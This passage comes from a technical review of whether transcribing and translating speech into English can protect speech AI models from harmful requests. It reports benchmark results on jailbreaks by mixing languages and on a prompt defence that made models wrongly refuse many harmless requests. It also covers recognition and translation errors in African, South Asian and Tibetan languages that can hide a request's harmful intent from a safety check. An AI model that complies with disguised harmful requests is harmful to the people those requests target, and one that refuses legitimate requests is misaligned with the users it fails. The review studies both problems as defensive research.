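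The rise for pairs without English is clearer. It appears in eight of the nine models, and the fall in refusals is statistically significant (p = 0.012). But mixing may not explain all of the rise, because the single-language average includes requests entirely in English, which was usually the safest language. If the average for English alone were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the other four languages would average 18.0%, and mixing them would have added 2.9 points instead of 4.5. A fairer test would compare German–Italian requests, for example, with requests entirely in German and requests entirely in Italian.

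The choice of model mattered far more than the mix of languages. Averaged over all the recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 4.8% of the harmful requests and Voxtral with 48.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 7.9% of requests in language pairs without English, while Gemma 4, an open model from Google, complied with 24.2% of requests in a single language. A developer could gain more by switching models than by adding a front end to a weak one. Inserting invented words near the key terms raised average harmful compliance further.

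### Weak safety or misunderstanding

Misunderstanding alone should make harmful compliance fall, not rise. The harmless prompts in *SpeechJBB* make it possible to check how much the models understood. They cover similar topics to the harmful ones and went through the same translation, mixing and speech synthesis. This is how the models responded to them on average:

| Language of the harmless request | Carried out | Deflected | Refused |
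|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 70.9% | 4.6% | 24.6% |
| English mixed with another language | 67.6% | 7.4% | 24.8% |
| Two languages other than English | 55.7% | 16.7% | 27.3% |

When requests mixed two languages other than English, the models understood less but gave more harmful help. The team concludes that the models' safety weakened separately from their comprehension. Leaving out deflections, as Shen and colleagues did for text, also suggests this. Harmful answers made up 17% of the remaining replies to single-language requests and 23% of those to requests mixing two languages other than English.

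This is good evidence against total misunderstanding, but a model may still understand enough of a sentence to give relevant help while missing the word that makes the request harmful. The harmless prompts can't reveal this error because they contain no such word. A front end could make the same error, and its English check would then receive a request that looked harmless.

Voxtral is the clearest case of weak safety. On language pairs without English, it carried out 68.5% of the harmless requests and complied with 49.8% of the harmful ones. It also answered 72.9% of spoken maths problems correctly, so it usually interpreted speech correctly.

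SALMoNN, an open model with 13 billion parameters, behaved quite differently. Its harmful compliance fell from 24.8% in a single language to 10.7% in language pairs without English, but the share of harmless requests it carried out also fell, from 27.6% to 12.7%. It refused 72.0% of harmful single-language requests and 61.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Without SALMoNN, average harmful compliance rose more steeply, from 15.3% in a single language to 22.2% in pairs without English.

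### The model that transcribed first

When the team gave the recordings directly to Audio Flamingo 3, one of the nine models, it described the sound instead of answering the request. They therefore had it write a transcript first and then respond to the transcript. This resembled the transcription step of a front end, but without translation into English.

Audio Flamingo 3 complied with 25.4% of the harmful requests overall, more than any other model except Voxtral and Gemma 4. It also deflected 27.3% of the harmful requests in pairs without English, more than twice the rate of any other model. Errors in the transcripts could explain this, since it transcribed English much better than the other languages. But it may simply be a weak model, as it answered only 6.3% of the spoken maths problems correctly.

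Audio Flamingo 3's results can't show whether transcribing first made it safer, because the team did not test it on the same requests without a transcript or have the other eight models write one. A controlled test would give each model the audio once and a transcript of the same audio once. The results do show that a model can write down a harmful request and then comply with it, so a defence that replaces the audio with text still depends on how well the answering model refuses harmful text requests.

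### Asking a model to work in English

*SpeechJBB* also tested a single-prompt defence that resembles a front end. The prompt told the model to answer clear requests directly. If a request was unclear, mixed or not in English, the model was to silently reconstruct it in English and base its answer only on that version. It was then to consider the request's intent, refuse if the request would clearly cause or enable harm, and avoid refusing merely because a topic was sensitive.

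These were the results across all the languages and pairs:

| Model | Harmful compliance before | After | Benign refusal before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25.4% | 21.8% | 29.3% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 3n | 8.2% | 3.1% | 45.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 29.2% | 7.7% | 15.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 9.7% | 10.8% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 12.1% | 6.7% | 17.5% | 50.8% |
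| Qwen3-Omni | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19.0% | 62.1% |
| SALMoNN | 17.7% | 30.8% | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| Voxtral | 48.3% | 21.8% | 7.2% | 69.0% |
| Average | 18.4% | 12.5% | 25.7% | 59.1% |

Seven of the nine models refused more harmful requests and complied with fewer, but all nine refused more harmless requests. On average, refusals rose by about 8 percentage points for harmful requests and 33 for harmless ones. The models also deflected more harmless requests, so the share they carried out fell from about 64% to 19%.

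GPT-4o had the worst trade-off. It refused 89.3% of harmless requests, up 78.5 points and slightly more than the 88.2% of harmful requests it refused, while its compliance with harmful requests fell by only 1.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse on both measures. Gemma 4 did best. Its compliance with harmful requests fell by 21.5 points, but it refused almost three times as many harmless requests as before.

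The harmless prompts are unusually hard to tell from harmful ones. For example, one asks for a program that encrypts a user's files, while its harmful counterpart asks for ransomware. Everyday questions would probably cause fewer wrong refusals. But GPT-4o refused only about one in nine of these prompts before the defence was added, so their difficulty doesn't explain the increase in wrong refusals.

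The prompt told the models both to reconstruct the request in English and to verify its intent, and the team did not test either instruction alone, so these drawbacks can't be attributed to the use of English. The intent check could have led the models to treat every request as suspicious, or poor reconstructions could have made harmless requests look strange. Separate results for the English recordings, which needed no translation, would have helped distinguish these explanations. If harmless English requests had been affected just as much, the intent check would be the more likely cause.

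A prompt like this also differs from a real front end because the model reconstructs the request silently and still receives the original audio. A developer has no English text to inspect and can't be sure that the model translated anything. The results are a reason for caution about asking a speech-native model to be its own translator and safety check, but they are much weaker evidence about separate components that each do one of these jobs.

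### African and Asian languages

Neither Roh and colleagues nor the *SpeechJBB* team tested speech in a low-resource language. Newer safety work covers such languages, but mostly in text. *IndicJR* (2026) tests jailbreaks in twelve South Asian languages and classes all of them, even Hindi, as low-resource compared with English. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), eight of ten models gave safe responses less often in Southeast Asian languages than in English. The exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

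Speech benchmarks are also covering more languages. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) measures how well models understand speech in 11 Southeast Asian languages. The multilingual recordings from Kang and colleagues contain harmful speech, but the team tested only guard models on them. Savoldi and colleagues' survey of speech models lists SeaLLMs-Audio, a model for Southeast Asia, as one of the few with safety tests beyond English, but doesn't give the results. Preprint searches up to October 2026 found no comparison of how answering models handle harmful speech in African or South Asian languages.

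Confusion would probably matter more in such a comparison than it did in European languages. Models deflected 16.7% of the harmless spoken requests in pairs without English. In *TukaBench*, they deflected harmless requests in Yorùbá more than twice as often, even though those requests were typed.

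## Step one: transcribing low-resource and mixed-language speech

The evidence on speech recognition is more direct than the evidence on refusals. Researchers have tested recognisers on real recordings in dozens of African languages, although the speakers were reading sentences, describing pictures or talking on podcasts, not making harmful requests. The best systems now transcribe more than nine in ten words correctly in spontaneous Swahili and about three in four in Yorùbá. When Yorùbá speakers mix in English, the best system gets little more than half the words right.

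### From sound to spelling

Omnilingual, an open recogniser that Meta released in 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages. As Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues explain in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), it cuts a recording into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds and turns each slice into a list of numbers. An *encoder*, a large neural network, then adjusts these numbers to represent speech sounds in the context of the surrounding slices. Meta did much of the encoder's training without transcripts, using 4.3 million hours of speech. It hid stretches of the audio and trained the encoder to pick out the missing content from among wrong alternatives.

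A *decoder* turns the encoder's output into text. Omnilingual has two kinds. The simpler one scores the possible characters for each slice of sound. The larger one resembles a language model and writes the transcript one character at a time, based on the audio and the text so far. It is usually more accurate because it has learned which spellings are likely, but it can also produce plausible text that the speaker never said.

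The recogniser also has to identify the language. Many systems do this implicitly as they transcribe, and some accept a language code from the developer. Without a code, Omnilingual's simpler decoder often writes in the wrong script, especially for low-resource languages, which makes nearly every character wrong. Keren and colleagues report that giving the larger decoder a code for the language and script largely fixes this. Developers of a service for one region can often supply the code, but developers of a general assistant may not know which language a caller will speak.

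A decoder that lacks data for a language can get the sounds right but the spelling wrong. The team trained an experimental version without German and played it the phrase "was kommt als nächstes" (what comes next). The simpler decoder wrote "vas comt als nekstes". The encoder had carried over what it learned from other languages, but the decoder had not been trained on German spelling. A German speaker could understand that transcript by reading it aloud, but a translation model might recognise only "als". When the larger decoder received a few transcribed German examples along with the recording, it wrote "was komt als nächstes".

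Omnilingual makes far fewer errors in languages with more transcribed speech. It got an average of 3.1% of characters wrong in languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech, and 18.0% in languages with less than 10 hours, which Keren and colleagues class as low-resource. It met their quality threshold of at most 10% of characters wrong in 236 of the 249 languages in the first group, but in only 195 of the 546 in the second.

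### Error rates by language

On standard English tests, leading systems often have a word error rate below 5%, as Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji note in *AfriVox-v2* (2026). They tested five recognisers on 14 African languages, using older test sets made mostly of read speech and newer recordings of spontaneous speech. These are the lowest word error rates that any of the five achieved in some of the languages:

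| Language | Mostly read speech | Spontaneous speech |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| Swahili | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| Zulu | 15.9% | 20.2% |
| Amharic | 22.2% | 24.9% |
| Yorùbá | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Igbo | 20.8% | 28.7% |
| Luganda | 19.4% | 31.5% |
| Fulani | 34.9% | 35.2% |

A developer who had to choose one system would do worse than this, because no system was best in every language. Sahara-v2 had the lowest average error rate on spontaneous speech, at 23.8%, but its error rate in Luganda was 39.3%. It is also a product of Intron Health, where all three authors work.

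Kinyarwanda and Swahili had lower error rates on spontaneous speech, which is usually harder to transcribe. Awobade and colleagues suspect that the systems had been trained on similar recordings.

*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same version of Omnilingual on read and spontaneous speech. The read sentences come from FLEURS, a widely used set of recordings in 102 languages, and the spontaneous speech comes from people describing pictures. The word error rate was 15.9% for read Amharic and 34.1% for spontaneous Amharic. In Lingala it rose from 12.1% to 35.3%. In Luganda it fell from 41.6% to 31.9%, so read speech is not always easier. But Omnilingual may have been trained on FLEURS, and scores on read speech are probably too optimistic for most languages.

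The choice of recogniser can matter more than the kind of speech. Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 publicly available models on 39 African languages in *PazaBench*. The two most accurate, both versions of Omnilingual, had median word error rates of 32% and 34%, compared with 98% for Whisper large-v3. Olufemi and colleagues measured rates above 100% for the same Whisper model on spontaneous speech in Amharic, Shona and Malagasy, all of which it officially supports. Both AudioGuard and the AHELM test used Whisper transcripts, so neither approach would work in Amharic without a different recogniser.

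The figures for South Asian languages are older. *SALSA* (Mittal, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier Whisper model on read speech from FLEURS and found word error rates of 35.9% in Hindi, 48.0% in Tamil and 108.2% in Gujarati. Fine-tuning the model on roughly 12 hours of speech per language lowered the rates to 19.3%, 38.0% and 55.7%. Joining the fine-tuned recogniser to a language model that already had some ability in Gujarati lowered the Gujarati rate further, to 34.6%.

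Fine-tuning helps in African languages too. Olufemi and colleagues tested Omnilingual in 19 of them. Its largest model had an average error rate of 52.3%, while a smaller model that they fine-tuned separately for each language averaged 31.5%. In Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, the rate fell from 85.2% to 36.6%. But fine-tuning made the models worse at transcribing read speech, raising their average error rate across six languages from 36.7% to 42.0%.

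Error rates can stay high even with more data. In *Nufo*, Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026) compiled 174 hours of speech in Ewe, which has millions of speakers in West Africa. Their best fine-tuned model still had a word error rate of 38.0%.

### Characters, words and tones

Word error rate counts a word with one wrong letter the same as a completely wrong word. The *character error rate* uses the same formula but counts letters instead of words. In the tests by Muchai and colleagues, one version of Omnilingual had a median word error rate of 34% but a median character error rate of 9%. A few wrong letters can make many words wrong. If 9% of letters were wrong at random, about 38% of five-letter words would contain at least one error (1 − 0.91⁵).

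Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, scored the features that make up each sound, as well as words and characters. On Yorùbá, the error rate was 78.8% for words, 30.5% for characters and 15.1% for features. Many of the wrong words therefore sounded close to the right ones, and a reader or a good translation model might recover some of them from context.

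Small errors can still change the meaning, particularly in a tonal language. Chen and colleagues found that tone was the hardest thing for the models to get right. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) gives the example of "igba", which can mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg" in Yorùbá depending on marks that a recogniser may leave out. Without the marks, the translation may use the wrong meaning. Many tests remove them before scoring, so a bare "igba" counts as correct whichever word the speaker meant.

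### Several languages in one utterance

Most recognisers are designed for one language per recording, and a single language label can't describe an utterance that contains two. Yan, Hamed and colleagues (2025) built *CS-FLEURS*, a set of code-switched recordings based on FLEURS sentences. Bilingual speakers read sentences in 14 languages with English mixed in. Whisper's character error rate on these recordings was 19.8%, compared with 8.4% on ordinary sentences in the same languages.

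A second part of the test mixes English into 45 languages, including Yorùbá, Swahili and Luganda. Whisper's character error rate rose from 22.0% to 40.1%. The speech is synthetic and spliced together, so the voice often changes when the language does, which probably makes it harder to transcribe than a real conversation.

Many transcription errors come from switching between scripts. In the recordings of real readers, the character error rate was 7.3% when both languages used the same script and 32.3% when they used different ones. Whisper did much better when Yan and colleagues had it translate the mixed speech directly into English, because it then had to write in only one script.

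*AfriSwitch* tests natural conversation instead. It contains 61 hours of code-switched speech from online videos and podcasts in 16 African languages and varieties, and the team has tested recognisers on 12 of them. These are some of the word error rates:

| Language | Sahara V2.5 | Omnilingual | Gemini 3.6 | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 24.6% | 52.0% | 45.1% | 51.8% |
| Swahili | 34.1% | 39.2% | 36.4% | 39.0% |
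| Luganda | 43.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 90.7% |
| Yorùbá | 45.5% | 70.3% | 77.3% | 74.6% |
| Igbo | 46.9% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| Zulu | 49.3% | 48.2% | 50.8% | 62.0% |
| Average of 12 languages | 35.9% | 51.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% |

Intron Health produced both *AfriSwitch* and Sahara V2.5, which is a newer version of its own system. The figures are optimistic for every system because the team supplied the main language of each utterance, which a real service would often have to identify.

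The lowest rate for Yorùbá is 45.5% here and 27.1% for spontaneous speech in *AfriVox-v2*. Language mixing may not explain all of the difference, since the recordings and scoring rules also differ. The lowest rate for Amharic is nearly the same in both, perhaps because the Amharic speakers mixed less. On average, about 13% of the words in their utterances were outside the main language, compared with 23% for Yorùbá.

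Average error rates can hide the loss of an utterance's topic. In one Swahili recording, a builder repeatedly uses the English phrase "plaster work", with varying pronunciation. Omnilingual left it out every time, which added only a few errors to the total. The transcript still describes a job as 90% finished, but a reader can't tell what the job is.

The English words in mixed speech may often name the topic. When Yan and colleagues had bilingual speakers rate their artificial sentences, the more natural ones mainly borrowed content words, such as nouns, from English. If someone asks for something harmful in Swahili but names it in English, a recogniser that drops the English could pass a harmless sentence to the safety check.

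Forced spelling is usually less serious. When an Amharic sentence mentioned Williams College and Yale University, Omnilingual and Gemini wrote the names in Ethiopic, the script used for Amharic. Each of these words counts as an error, but an Amharic reader could sound the names out. The error rate therefore exaggerates the loss of meaning here, unlike in the builder's case, where it understated the loss.

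A recogniser may also translate the borrowed word into the main language. Suppose the Kenyan farmer says "fertiliser" in a Swahili sentence and the recogniser writes "mbolea". That counts as an error even though most of the meaning survives. But "mbolea" can also mean manure, so the English translation might not match what she said. Ashungafac and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

One response is to identify all the languages in an utterance instead of choosing one. *Code-Switching Spoken Language Identification as Multi-Label Set Prediction* (2026) takes this approach, and its tests include South African soap operas whose characters mix English, Xhosa and Zulu. With a correct set of labels, the recogniser could allow for English words, but it would still have to detect where they begin and end.

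### Losing the word that matters

Two transcripts can have the same error rate and very different effects. Suppose someone asks in Swahili, "Je, naweza kufua sweta ya sufu kwa maji moto?" (Can I wash a wool sweater in hot water?). The question has nine words, and each of these transcripts leaves out one of them:

| Transcript | Missing word | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| naweza kufua sweta ya sufu kwa maji moto | je (marks a question) | 11.1% | Can I wash a wool sweater in hot water? |
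| je naweza kufua sweta ya sufu kwa maji | moto (hot) | 11.1% | Can I wash a wool sweater in water? |

The first transcript would get the right answer. The second would probably get a yes, and the sweater would shrink.

If the intent of a request depends on three words, and each is as likely to be wrong as any other word, the chance that all three are transcribed correctly is roughly (1 − *w*)³, where *w* is the word error rate. That chance is 86% at an error rate of 5%, which is typical of English tests, 39% at the 27% rate for spontaneous Yorùbá, and 16% at the 45.5% rate for Yorùbá mixed with English.

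These figures are probably lower than the true meaning survival rate in most cases, because a misspelled word may still be recognisable, the rest of the sentence gives clues, and errors tend to cluster in the worst recordings. However, the important words in a harmful request may be rarer than average and therefore harder to transcribe.

The evidence on rare words is mixed. Awobade and colleagues describe names and numbers as a major weakness even for the best system, Sahara-v2. Its word error rate was 23.1% in sentences with names and 20.3% in sentences with numbers, compared with 16.1% in general material. But the other four systems did about as well on sentences with names as on general material. Word error rate also covers every word in those sentences, so it doesn't show how often the names themselves were wrong. A better test for this defence would have native speakers read each transcript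 and judge whether the original request is still clear.

### Invented text and confidence scores

Recognisers sometimes write words that nobody said. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR)* (2026) reports an extreme case from Gemma-3n, a small open model from Google. On 50 Bible recordings in each of three Ghanaian languages, its word error rates were 216% in Ewe, 337% in Twi and 344% in Dagbani. Substitutions and deletions can't add up to more than 100%, so in Dagbani the model must have inserted at least 2.4 extra words for every word in the correct transcript. Its successor, Gemma-4, added fewer words but got hardly any right, with error rates just under 100% in Ewe and Dagbani.

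Some invented text is repetition. When Mittal and colleagues joined a language model to Whisper, the language model could repeat itself until it reached the length limit if Whisper recognised the speech poorly. They trained a simple model to predict the length of a transcript from the length of the recording, and cut off any transcript that ran far longer than predicted. A front end could use the same check to reject suspicious transcripts. The check would not catch invented text of a plausible length, or a substitution such as "mosquitoes" for "mushroom" in the Hindi farming query.

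Developers might try to catch those errors with a *confidence score*. A decoder assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the score can be the average probability of the pieces it selects. A low score suggests that the decoder had several close alternatives, as it might with a mumbled word. The service could then ask the user to repeat the request.

A high score is less informative. It means that the model gave the text a high probability based on the audio and its training, and it can do the same for a fluent mistake. The score also covers only the words in the transcript. If the recogniser drops "plaster work", the missing words can't receive a low probability, although the words on either side might score lower than usual. Neither *PazaBench* nor *AfriSwitch* reports confidence scores, so they can't show how well scores would separate good transcripts from bad ones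 in Yorùbá or Zulu.

Comparing transcripts from several recognisers could give another warning of errors. In a Nigerian Pidgin recording from *AfriSwitch*, the speaker says "gats", roughly meaning "have to", which the four systems wrote as "gatz", "guys", "Gas" and "You guys". The speaker also says "I dey do am professionally now" (I do it professionally now). Omnilingual turned this into "are you doing professionally now", while the other three kept it as a statement. A front end could ask the speaker to repeat themselves when the transcripts disagree. This would require running more than one recogniser and would still miss an error that all the recognisers shared.

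### Meaning that only the audio keeps

A speech-native model can sometimes understand a request that a speech recogniser transcribes wrongly. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, compared Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes audio directly, with a cascade in which Whisper transcribes the audio for a text model from the same Qwen family. They fine-tuned both on the same written commands and tested them on spoken English commands with other voices in the background.

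In one example, the user said "Heat down" and Whisper wrote "Feet down". The text model concluded that the user wanted to deactivate their feet, while the speech-native model correctly turned down the heat. On a set of home-assistant requests, the larger models identified the user's intent this often:

| Input | Speech-native model | Whisper and text model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct written text | 91.6% | 91.2% |
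| Clear speech | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Speech with moderate background voices | 59.5% | 50.7% |
| Background voices as loud as the speaker | 33.3% | 26.1% |

The two were almost equal when given correct text, so the gap in the other rows comes from how they handle speech. Transcription with Whisper lowered the text model's accuracy by about nine points, even for clear English.

The speech-native model was better at the gist of a request than at its details, which harmful requests often depend on. When asked for rap music, it correctly chose to play music but picked rock, although Whisper had transcribed the request perfectly. Its advantage in identifying specific items, such as a type of music or a date, was small and disappeared in some tests with the smaller models.

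Choi and colleagues tested only English and one family of models, so the advantage may not carry over to languages that a speech-native model barely understands. Gemini 3.6, which also takes audio directly, had a word error rate of 96% on code-switched Luganda, although a model that transcribes badly can still pick up some of the meaning.

Where the advantage does carry over, placing the safety check on the transcript is risky. If the recogniser turns a harmful request into a harmless sentence, the check will let it through, and the answering model may still recover the original request from the audio.

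## Step two: translating the speech into English

Several teams have measured speech translation for low-resource languages directly, but they used harmless sentences, mostly read aloud from the news. Figures on offensive content come from translations of written text. Neither kind of test includes harmful spoken requests, so any estimate of how well translation preserves their intent has to be based on more general errors.

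### Scoring a translation

The best-known score, BLEU, compares a system's output with a human translation, called the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times b \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *pₙ* is the share of *n*-word runs in the output that also appear in the reference, and *b* lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is the earlier question about the sweater, "Can I wash a wool sweater in hot water?" Ignoring punctuation, two possible translations would score as follows:

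| Translation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Can I wash a wool sweater in water | 77 |
| Is it safe to wash woollen jumpers in hot water | 0 |

The translation that loses "hot" scores well, while the accurate paraphrase gets zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which smooths out such extremes, but a good average doesn't show that the translations kept the important words.

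COMET-type scores are based on meaning instead of wording. A neural network turns the sentences into numerical representations and uses them to predict the quality of the translation. SSA-COMET is a version for African languages.

These scores can be too high for poor translations. *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested SeamlessM4T, a speech translation model from Meta, on translating English speech into Igbo and Yorùbá. The model scored 53.1 and 55.4 on SSA-COMET, although much of its output was still in English. After fine-tuning on Nigerian languages, it scored 64.6 and 68.5.

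Automatic scores are also poor at judging single sentences. When Papi and colleagues used two COMET-like metrics to rank three systems' translations of the same sentence, the rankings correlated only weakly with those of native speakers (0.15 and 0.13 on average). The metrics were much better at comparing systems overall. A developer can therefore use them to help choose a translation system, but not to check whether a particular request kept its intent in translation.

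### The two routes in well-resourced languages

In *Hearing to Translate*, Papi and colleagues tested 12 cascades, four direct translation models and six speech-native models, all with fewer than 32 billion parameters. They found cascades the most reliable overall. The systems translated German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese into English, and English into those languages and Dutch.

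On read speech translated into English, Whisper paired with the language model Aya scored 92.6 on a COMET-type scale, and the speech-native Qwen3-Omni scored 93.5. SeamlessM4T scored 88.3, and Whisper translating directly scored 84.8. Human judges would confirm a two-point difference on this scale about 90% of the time.

Much of the cascades' success seems to come from the language models that do the translating. When Papi and colleagues built cascades around Qwen3, these usually did slightly worse than Qwen3-Omni, the speech-native model from the same family.

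Cascades did worse than most speech-native models in noise. Their recognisers often transcribed words that weren't spoken, and the language models, which never received the audio, repeated those words or added to them. A safety check can then receive a fluent English sentence with no sign of the error.

Native speakers also marked errors in 60 translations for each of eight language directions, from one system of each kind. Mistranslations made up 41–46% of the errors and wrong terms another 12–14%. Voxtral, the speech-native model, made ten omissions, compared with six for the cascade and five for SeamlessM4T. These counts are too small to rank the systems, but they show that omissions are fairly rare in well-resourced languages.

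A direct system can also produce a transcript for checking, alongside the translation. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (Luu and Bojar, 2025) describes models that do this. On English talks translated into German, the best model roughly matched a cascade of Whisper and NLLB, Meta's text translation model. It scored 32.0 BLEU against the cascade's 31.1 in one test, and 29.2 against 30.5 in another. Its transcripts were less accurate than Whisper's, with word error rates of 8.2% against 6.7% in the first test and 22.6% against 11.8% in the second.

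A developer could check both the transcript and the translation for safety. But a cascade translates the transcript, while this model produces both texts from the audio, so a correct transcript is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it would be in a cascade. Luu and Bojar also trained their model on about 400 hours of talks with transcripts and translations, and few low-resource languages have such data.

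### The two routes in low-resource languages

Maltais and colleagues tested speech in Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin. Paid participants read news sentences aloud, and the team re-recorded any test audio with problems such as background noise, so a real phone call would probably be harder. The cascade used Omnilingual to transcribe the speech and NLLB to translate it, except in Pidgin, where a small language model called Tiny Aya did the translating. These were the SSA-COMET scores for translation into English:

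| Language | Cascade | SeamlessM4T, fine-tuned for each language | Gemini 3.1, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 54.1 | 54.9 | 69.4 |
| Igbo | 42.9 | 52.4 | 56.2 |
| Yorùbá | 50.6 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 54.2 | 50.7 | 66.7 |

Gemini 3.1, which translated straight from the audio, was best in all four languages. Other speech-native models were much weaker. GPT-Audio, for example, scored only 36.0 in Yorùbá.

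Maltais and colleagues attribute the cascade's lower scores to transcription errors that carry over into the translation. The translation model also matters, at least in Yorùbá. Replacing NLLB with Tiny Aya while keeping the same recogniser lowered the Yorùbá score from 50.6 to 35.5, but lowered the Hausa score by less than two points.

People found larger differences between the systems. Three bilingual speakers of each language rated 100 translations from 0 to 100, after a synthetic voice had read them in English:

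| Language | Cascade | SeamlessM4T | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 75.0 | 4.1 | 99.2 |
| Igbo | 47.5 | 29.0 | 72.8 |
| Yorùbá | 74.7 | 59.3 | 93.2 |

These ratings measure quality rather than the share of requests that survived translation, but they suggest that a developer could trust a Hausa translation far more than an Igbo one. Direct translation can do better than the SeamlessM4T ratings suggest, because the team had to use an older version of the model to produce speech.

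A specialised direct model also beat the cascades in Tibetan, by a small margin. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ti-Audio*, trained one model on about 460 hours of speech in three Tibetan dialects. They compared it with four cascades, the best of which passed transcripts from a fine-tuned recogniser to Gemini 3 Flash. They also gave Gemini the audio on its own, and written Tibetan with no speech involved. The BLEU scores were:

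| System | Amdo | Kham | Ü-Tsang | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti-Audio | 20.59 | 22.11 | 23.45 | 22.05 |
| Best cascade | 20.80 | 21.69 | 21.49 | 21.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, from audio | 1.64 | 2.52 | 4.27 | 2.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, from written text | 25.03 | 26.53 | 26.42 | 25.99 |

The 4.7-point gap between Gemini's score on written text and the best cascade's score roughly indicates how much transcription errors harm translation. The cascade's recogniser had a word error rate of 26.8%, compared with 14.5% for Ti-Audio, which can also transcribe. Passing Ti-Audio's transcripts to Gemini might therefore have beaten both systems, but Wang and colleagues don't report that combination. They also don't name the language the systems translated into, so the scores may not apply to English.

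Gemini was the best system for Nigerian speech and nearly useless for Tibetan speech, although it was the best translator of written Tibetan. The two studies used different versions of Gemini, but a developer still can't use the same route for every language.

For some languages, direct translation may be the only option. *MGhana-ST* (2026) trains a model on less than 13 hours of recordings to translate Twi, Ga, Ewe and Fante speech into English. It doesn't compare the model with a cascade, citing the lack of a known recogniser that was accurate enough. A service in these languages would have no reliable transcript, so its safety check would depend entirely on the English translation.

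### What can happen to harmful intent

Like speech recognition, translation can drop the harmful part of a request by leaving out a word or replacing a specific term with a vague one.

Translation can also soften a request. Swahili speakers call rat poison "dawa ya panya", literally "medicine for rats". A word-for-word translation would give the safety check a sentence about medicine. Tone is hard to preserve too. As *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT* notes, Nepali has honorific forms with no direct English equivalents, so a threat could lose some of its force.

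Slang causes similar problems. In Kenya and Tanzania, "unga" means flour, but it is also slang for hard drugs. A question about where to buy unga could reach the check as a question about groceries. The literal translation may be the right one, because most people who ask about unga want flour.

Even a correct translation can lose the meaning of a local reference. Nigerian students use "expo" for leaked exam answers. A translator could reasonably leave the word as it is, since it is already English, but a safety check might misread it as "exhibition". This adds to the difficulty of the locally written prompts in *TukaBench*, where English refusals were already weaker. A check that accounts for Nigerian usage could help more than a better translator.

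Translation sometimes fails altogether. SeamlessM4T doesn't support Hausa, so Maltais and colleagues had to label the Hausa speech as Arabic, and the model often left it untranslated or repeated words. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in well-resourced languages. A cascade of Whisper and Gemma 3 got stuck repeating phrases when it translated Spanish, French and Italian into English, and its average quality score in these languages fell to about 0.39 out of 1. Qwen3-Omni averaged 0.84 on the full test.

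Some translation failures are easier to catch than a plausible mistranslation. A front end can check whether the output is in English, as Papi and colleagues did when scoring translations, and look for repeated phrases. A language model used as a translator may also refuse to translate a harmful request, which at least gives the developer a warning.

### Offensive content that the speaker never said

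A translation can also contain an insult or obscenity that was not in the original, which researchers call *added toxicity*. This could make a safety check block a harmless user. Published rates for text are low:

- *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced NLLB, found possible added toxicity in 0.27% of translations into English and 0.80% of translations out of English. Some of these may have been false alarms from the word lists used to detect it.
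- *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) found rates from 0% to 5% depending on the language, with all but 13 languages below 1%. It left out languages with higher rates because their word lists appeared to be faulty.
- *Omnilingual MT* (2026) used a trained classifier instead and flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations for every system it tested, across 207 languages.

The rate for translation into English matters most here. It is 0.27%, so about 27 in every 10,000 harmless requests would gain an offensive word. That is far lower than the benign refusal rates of the speech guards and models described earlier.

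The risk varies with the terms in a sentence, though. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, the rate of added toxicity was highest for sentences with made-up words, at 3.0%, compared with 1.5% for terms about sexual orientation and 0.4% for terms about ability. The paper found no correlation between a language's rate of added toxicity and its translation quality (r = −0.06), so a developer can't assume that a more accurate translator will add less toxicity.

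These rates leave out the effect of speech recognition errors. Suppose someone says "Nataka kumpiga mama picha" (I want to take a photo of Mum) and the recogniser misses the last word. "Nataka kumpiga mama" means "I want to hit Mum". The shortened sentence would be translated correctly, but the system would have added violence to a harmless request. *Seamless* (2023), which covers speech translation, counts added toxicity as a critical error. It introduces a detector called MuTox and describes ways to reduce added toxicity.

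These measures have two further limits as evidence for the defence. They count offensive content that a translation adds but not content it removes, and a missed jailbreak is more likely to come from a removal. They also cover only offensive language, and a request for instructions to commit fraud can be polite.

### Mixed languages and separate sentences

Many translation models require the developer to name one source language. If a sentence labelled as Swahili contains English words, the model may copy them, translate them wrongly or leave them out. Copying them is usually best for an English safety check, if the recogniser transcribed them correctly.

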